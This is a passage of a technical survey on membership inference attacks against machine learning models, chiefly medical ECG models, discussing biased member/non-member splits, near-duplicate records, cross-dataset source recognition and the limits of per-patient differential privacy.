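The way the researchers filtered non-members may still bias the results. They discarded a non-member if 20% or more of its sequences of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in the training data. This removed near-copies of training texts, but it may also have left non-members with fewer stock phrases than the members. Such texts could be harder to predict even for a model that had trained on neither group, and a blind attack that counts single words wouldn't detect the difference. This bias seems unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99, but running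 the attacks on a reference model that hadn't trained on GSM8K would be a good check.

The shifted version, whose members were picked at random, covers seven of the nine kinds of text and leaves out the two where random picking made little difference to the vocabulary. Every attack's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven. Each attack's largest change was between 0.09 and 0.42.

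The changes went in both directions. On mathematics from the web, the AUC of the simple loss attack rose by 0.29, while the AUC of an attack that divides the loss by the text's compressed size fell by 0.31 with the same model and texts. A poorly matched comparison can therefore hide or exaggerate leakage, depending on the attack.

The shifted version changes the members, so the model may have memorised the new ones to a different degree than the old ones. But that wouldn't easily explain why the results of two attacks based on the same loss moved in opposite directions.

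### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

A random split can separate two nearly identical records, so that the model trains on one and the auditor uses the other as a non-member. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, using news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned copies of a language model and set the attack's threshold using articles with no near-duplicates in the training data, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack flagged as members 99.7% of the non-members that had a near-duplicate in the training data.

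Even a few such records can ruin a false-positive rate. If 5% of non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7% ≈ 5.9%.

Removing the closest copies and retraining still left a false-positive rate of 92%, at a threshold meant to give 5%, for articles whose remaining near-duplicates had a similarity score of 0.5 to 0.7 (1 means identical).

Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the exact record from that of its near-duplicates by including or excluding each independently. The table gives the AUC for detecting each change:

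| Model | Adding the record when no near-duplicates are present | Adding near-duplicates when the record is absent | Adding the record when near-duplicates are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Language model | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Near-duplicates were an almost complete substitute for the exact record in the image classifier, but not in the language model. The type of training seems to cause this difference. When the researchers used the same network and target texts for both tasks, the AUC for detecting whether the record had been added to its near-duplicates was 0.53 for classification and 1.00 for language modelling.

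Flagging a held-out ECG window that nearly duplicates a training window from the same person is a false positive if the auditor is asking whether that window was in the training data, but correct if the auditor is asking whether any of the person's data was. An auditor who splits by window will therefore probably understate the risk to people.

Splitting by person prevents most of this, but some people may have two identifiers or records at two hospitals. Knolle and colleagues also note that relatives can resemble each other. When such records end up on both sides of the split, they tend to raise the non-members' scores and make leakage look smaller. In a study of several hospitals, the developer should therefore link each person's records across hospitals before assigning anyone to a group.

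### Retraining costs and small cohorts

The most informative design also takes the most computation. For the study of later recordings, Knolle and colleagues trained 5,200 models, which took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The differential privacy experiments used most of that time. The other experiments took 1,681 hours, including about 5.3 hours for each model trained on the larger ECG dataset.

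This is practical for moderately sized medical models. The developer of a model that takes much more compute to train can still hold out one random group of people, which requires no extra training runs but measures only the average leakage.

Small cohorts are a separate problem, because training more models doesn't add people to the sample. Training 200 models on random halves of a dataset of 15 patients from one hospital would give precise estimates for those 15 people, but would reveal little about how often an attack would wrongly flag the hospital's other patients. Comparing people within each hospital makes the problem worse, since every hospital would need its own 99 non-members to set a threshold with an expected false-positive rate of 1%.

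### Whether attacks detect only artefacts

Even when patients are randomly selected for the training data, membership inference attacks on medical models can identify almost perfectly whether some of them were included, so the attacks detect more than dataset artefacts.

These results also make memorisation more plausible in the ECG audit by Wang and colleagues. Knolle and colleagues detected memorisation of individual patients in ECG classifiers that were each trained on about 73,000 people, while some of Wang and colleagues' encoders were trained on 15 or fewer. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers learned from diagnoses and the encoders learned without labels.

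But evidence that some medical models memorise patients can't show how much memorisation contributed to a particular cross-dataset result, so the cause of the perfect AUCs in that audit remains unknown.

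## Whether recognising the contributing dataset is itself a privacy harm

An attack that recognises only the dataset may still reveal something private. Wang and colleagues defend their ECG audit partly on these grounds.

### The case for cross-dataset tests

Real attackers don't work with members and non-members split at random from one dataset. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of its customers were in a hospital's training data. The insurer has recordings from many hospitals, and most of its customers have never visited this one. A test that uses only the hospital's own patients as non-members leaves out most of the people the insurer would check.

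Membership also often matters because it implies something about where someone has been. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a model that predicts when patients will be discharged. Learning that someone was in its training data would reveal that they had visited one of the contributing hospitals during a certain period. An attack that detected only which hospital a record came from might seem equally harmful.

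*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) describes a similar case in which a hospital trains a model only on its diabetic patients. An attacker who discovers that Alice was in the training data can conclude that she is very likely diabetic. But this hospital treats most people in the community, so an attack that detected only whether someone was a patient there would flag most of her neighbours too. To learn her diagnosis, the attacker has to distinguish her from the hospital's other patients.

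### Training on one hospital, school or census extract

The most developed version of the defence comes from Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. They argue that random splits ignore a common feature of real training data, which is that the records share a source. They propose a different experiment:

1. Pick one of several hospitals at random, without telling the attacker which.
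2. Train a model on records from that hospital.
3. Flip a fair coin. On heads, give the attacker a record from the training data. On tails, give them a record from one of the other hospitals.
4. Give the attacker access to the model, and ask how the coin landed.

An attacker without the model can only guess, because each hospital is as likely to have supplied the record on heads as on tails. This improves on evaluations where the training dataset is known and a blind attack can succeed.

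The model could reveal which hospital supplied its training data without having memorised any patient. Because the non-members all come from other hospitals, an attacker who could also tell which hospital a record came from would classify every record correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the attacker can distinguish the training hospital's patients who were in the training data from those who weren't.

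Humphries and colleagues trained small neural networks on several kinds of records, with and without differential privacy. They used existing attacks that were not designed to exploit a shared source. For comparison, they pooled the members and non-members, split them at random and trained new models.

| Records | Members | Non-members | Attacker advantage compared with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
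| Heart disease | All patients from one of four hospital datasets | All patients from the other three | Significantly higher |
| School performance | 423 students at one Portuguese school | 226 students at another | Higher |
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 from one health region | 10,000 from other regions | Modestly higher |
| 1994 US census | 10,000 from one research group's extract | 10,000 from another group's extract | Considerably higher |

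Both extracts came from the same census, but the research groups had selected their records differently. That difference was enough to help the attacks, and differential privacy did little to prevent this.

Humphries and colleagues conclude that random-split evaluations can seriously underestimate the risk from membership inference, and that differential privacy doesn't guarantee protection when members share a source. They stress that this isn't a flaw in differential privacy itself.

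Another of their experiments suggests that the attacks were detecting differences in makeup between the members and the non-members. They trained models to predict whether people had high incomes, varied the share of men in the training data, and used non-members who were half men and half women. An unbalanced training set could greatly increase the attacker's advantage. But the models were about as accurate on held-out people with the same gender balance as on the members, especially under strong differential privacy.

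Humphries and colleagues warn that a developer who saw this result might wrongly think the model was safe. The result also suggests that the attacks would have flagged many of the held-out people, so the attacks were probably detecting the gender balance more than who was in the training data.

The advantage could also fall below zero. Women's incomes were easier to predict, even for models trained only on men, so the attacks tended to misclassify non-members as members. A random split therefore doesn't always give the lower estimate of risk.

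Even and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that non-members from a different source make leakage look larger than it is. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as leakage.

### Removing a person or an institution

Suppose an attacker learns something about a patient from a model. There are two ways to ask whether the training data was responsible:

- Would the attacker have learned the same thing if the developer had left out this person's data and kept everyone else's?
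- Would the attacker have learned the same thing if the developer had left out the whole institution's data?

Even and colleagues define memorisation by the effect of one record, which is close to asking what would change if one person's data were removed. Humphries and colleagues count anything that helps an attacker tell members from non-members, including the effect of an institution's data as a whole.

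The earlier example of a 1.4 gap in average scores shows how much the answers can differ. The gap had three causes: members' recordings were intrinsically easier (0.8), the model was familiar with their source (0.5), and it had memorised them individually (0.1). Leaving one person out of training would lower that person's score by only 0.1. Leaving out the whole institution would lower it by 0.6, because the model would also be unfamiliar with the source. The other 0.8 would remain in both cases.

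Neither question can therefore be answered directly from a cross-dataset result. Although subtracting a reference model's scores isolates memorisation poorly, it is a reasonable way to estimate the institution's effect.

Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, tested the institution-removed question more directly. They studied LORIS, a public model that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. They trained many models on different combinations of six patient groups from published studies, each with 35 to 964 people. They then trained a classifier to infer from a model's outputs or parameters which groups it had trained on.

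With enough access to the model, the classifier could reliably detect the 35-patient group in training sets of hundreds to thousands of people. Each group was in the training data for some models and not for others, so an attack had to detect the group's effect on the model rather than just recognise its records.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues note that recognising the contributing dataset is easier than identifying one patient. Recognising the dataset also doesn't show whether the attack would mistake other patients from the same hospitals for members.

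### When everyone knows which hospital it was

The harm a dataset-recognising attack can do depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a hospital has announced that it trained a model on its patients' ECGs, and an attacker has a recording with traces of that hospital's equipment. If the attacker recognises those traces, they can tell from the recording that the person was a patient there, and they already know from the announcement that the hospital supplied the data. They then learn nothing more from the model if it has not memorised any patient's recording.

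The attack on LORIS is similar in practice, because its developers had already published which patient groups they used. The experiment shows that such a model could expose the source of its data if that source were secret.

The model could still help in one case, where the attacker does not know what the hospital's recordings look like and a high score could show that an unlabelled recording came from there. That would breach the patient's privacy, but it would affect patients whose data the hospital left out just as much. The model would be acting as a detector for the hospital's equipment, and the attacker could build a similar detector from any other collection of the hospital's recordings.

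### When the hospital is secret

The defence is stronger if the developer hasn't said where the data came from. Suppose one of ten hospitals supplied it, and each is equally likely. An attacker tests the model with recordings from one of them, using a test that comes out positive 90% of the time if that hospital supplied the data and 5% of the time if it didn't. A positive result raises the probability that it was this hospital from 10% to

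(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

The attacker has learned a fact about the hospital from the model. A recording of any of the hospital's patients might have been enough, even if that patient wasn't in the training data, so an attacker who had been a patient there could have used a recording of themselves. The hospital may have good reasons to keep its involvement secret, and its patients may object to that involvement, but no single patient could have kept it secret by refusing to take part.

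To infer something about a particular patient from this, the attacker also has to know that the patient went to that hospital. If artefacts in the patient's recording reveal the hospital, the attacker knew it before querying the model.

A harder case, and probably the best example for the defence, is one where the developer says only that the training data came from an HIV clinic. The attacker can't tell from a recording alone that it was made at the clinic, but the model gives unusually high scores to anything recorded on the clinic's equipment. A high score then suggests that the person recorded visited an HIV clinic. This inference is a serious harm to that person, and it wouldn't have happened if the clinic had kept its data out of training.

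Even so, the attack would expose the clinic's other patients in the same way, whether or not their data was used. Calling it a leak of whose data was in the training set would understate how many people it affects and suggest the wrong remedy, because removing one patient's recordings wouldn't help that patient.

### From the hospital to the patient

If the attacker knows the hospital, the remaining question is how many of its patients were in the training data. Suppose the insurer has recordings of 10,000 people, including 1,000 of the hospital's patients, and its attack flags exactly those 1,000. The table compares a developer who used data from 95% of these patients with one who used data from 5%.

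| | 95% included | 5% included |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly flagged | 950 | 50 |
| Non-members wrongly flagged | 50 | 950 |
| Chance that a flagged person was a member | 95% | 5% |
| False-positive rate among all non-members | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| False-positive rate among people from other hospitals | 0% | 0% |

A cross-dataset evaluation would give an AUC of 1 whether the developer used nearly everyone's data or only a few people's. The result is useful to the insurer in the first case, which Wang and colleagues say is common, but it is weak evidence about any one patient in the second.

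The experiment that Humphries and colleagues propose can't make this distinction either. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) raises a related problem that arises when members are rare. Allowing more false positives makes an attack's threshold more stable, but more of the records it labels as members are then likely to be non-members.

Even if the developer used 95% of the hospital's patients, an insurer that already knows which hospital supplied the data and can recognise its recordings doesn't need the model. It could flag the same 1,000 people and be right just as often. If the hospital's identity was secret, the model gives the insurer evidence of which hospital it was. Under the earlier assumptions, a positive test would then raise the probability that any given patient of that hospital was a member from 9.5% to 63% if the developer used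 95% of patients, but only from 0.5% to 3.3% if it used 5%.

These figures assume that the developer chose patients at random. If it used only people with heart failure, and they made up 5% of the hospital's patients, someone whose recording showed clear signs of heart failure would have much more than a 5% chance of having been included. But the attacker could already see those signs in the recording.

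### Why individual differential privacy allows this

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn the traces of a hospital's equipment from the combined data of its patients, because the guarantee limits only how much adding any one patient's data can change the model.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) conclude in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy limits causal effects and not statistical associations. In their example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, join a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer also reveals something about Ada, because he inherited some of her genes. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's answer on the survey's results, but it doesn't limit everything the results reveal about her, because Byron's answer would remain if she left the survey.

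Many experts think an inference about a person violates their privacy only if it depends on that person's data. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, use the example of a 40-year-old smoker, Mr S. Medical research shows that he has a higher risk of cancer, but this didn't violate his privacy, since the researchers could have discovered it without his data. Counting such inferences as violations would mean treating scientific research as a privacy attack.

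Tonekaboni and colleagues make a similar distinction for health-record models. A model should be able to suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only hypertension and knee pain just because tuberculosis appears in that patient's training record.

As in the smoking example, an attacker could recognise a contributing hospital without any particular patient's data. But researchers could have learned from other hospitals that smoking causes cancer, whereas knowing which hospital supplied the training data teaches nobody anything about medicine. The argument about Mr S. therefore shows that recognising the hospital doesn't breach one patient's privacy, but the hospital and its patients may still have a legitimate interest in keeping its contribution secret.

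### What protecting a whole hospital would take

Humphries and colleagues show how quickly the individual guarantee weakens for groups. With a random split, they prove that the attacker's advantage is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

where δ is a small allowance for the guarantee failing. If δ is negligible, the limit is 0.46 when ε is 1 and 0.05 when ε is 0.1.

This proof doesn't work if the records share a source. In the extreme case, all n records from a hospital are identical, so switching to another hospital changes every record. The individual guarantee then allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e^(nε), instead of e^ε. With only 100 records and an ε of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and the limit on the attacker's advantage is 0.9999. The guarantee no longer rules out an attack that successful, though actual attacks may do worse.

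A developer who wants to protect a hospital of 1,000 patients with an ε of 1 could give each patient an ε of 0.001. Alternatively, the developer could make the hospital the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee treats as a single contributor. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, emphasises that ε means little unless this unit is known. An ε of 1 for each patient is a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 for each hospital.

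Protecting hospitals is harder than protecting patients because developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, which has to hide the largest change that one unit (a patient or a hospital) could make. Suppose a developer wants to publish the share of patients with some condition, using data from 20 hospitals with 1,000 patients each. One patient can change the result by at most 1/20,000, but one hospital can change it by up to 1/20. Protecting hospitals therefore takes 1,000 times as much noise for the same ε.

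If a model trains on data from only one hospital, strong protection at this level would make it almost useless. It would have to come out nearly the same whichever hospital supplied the data, so it could learn very little from that data.

Even protection for whole hospitals wouldn't stop an attacker from combining a public announcement with the artefacts in a recording. This information doesn't come from the model, as in the earlier example of a model that always gives the same output.

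### What to call a cross-dataset result

Without further tests, a successful cross-dataset attack is best described as source recognition. It uses the model's outputs to tell people in the training dataset from people in the other datasets. Its success doesn't show that training on the dataset made the attack possible, since it might have worked just as well on a model trained on different data.

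On the institution-removed reading, a successful attack is evidence that a dataset contributed to training if the same attack fails on similar models trained without that dataset. Before calling the result a privacy leak, an auditor should also check that the attacker didn't already know the source. The embedding and learned attacks on the ECG encoders don't pass this check because they require known members, so anyone who can run them as Wang and colleagues did already knows at least one dataset that contributed. The score-only attack is the only one that could reveal a source the attacker didn't know.

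On the person-removed reading, the result shouldn't be called memorisation or proof that a particular person took part. An auditor who knows what share of the source's people were included can still say how likely someone from that source was to be a member. For example, the auditor could accurately report that the attack identifies patients of a hospital that included 95% of its patients. Any reported false-positive rate should be described as applying to people from other datasets, because the rate for the hospital's remaining patients could be as high as 100%.
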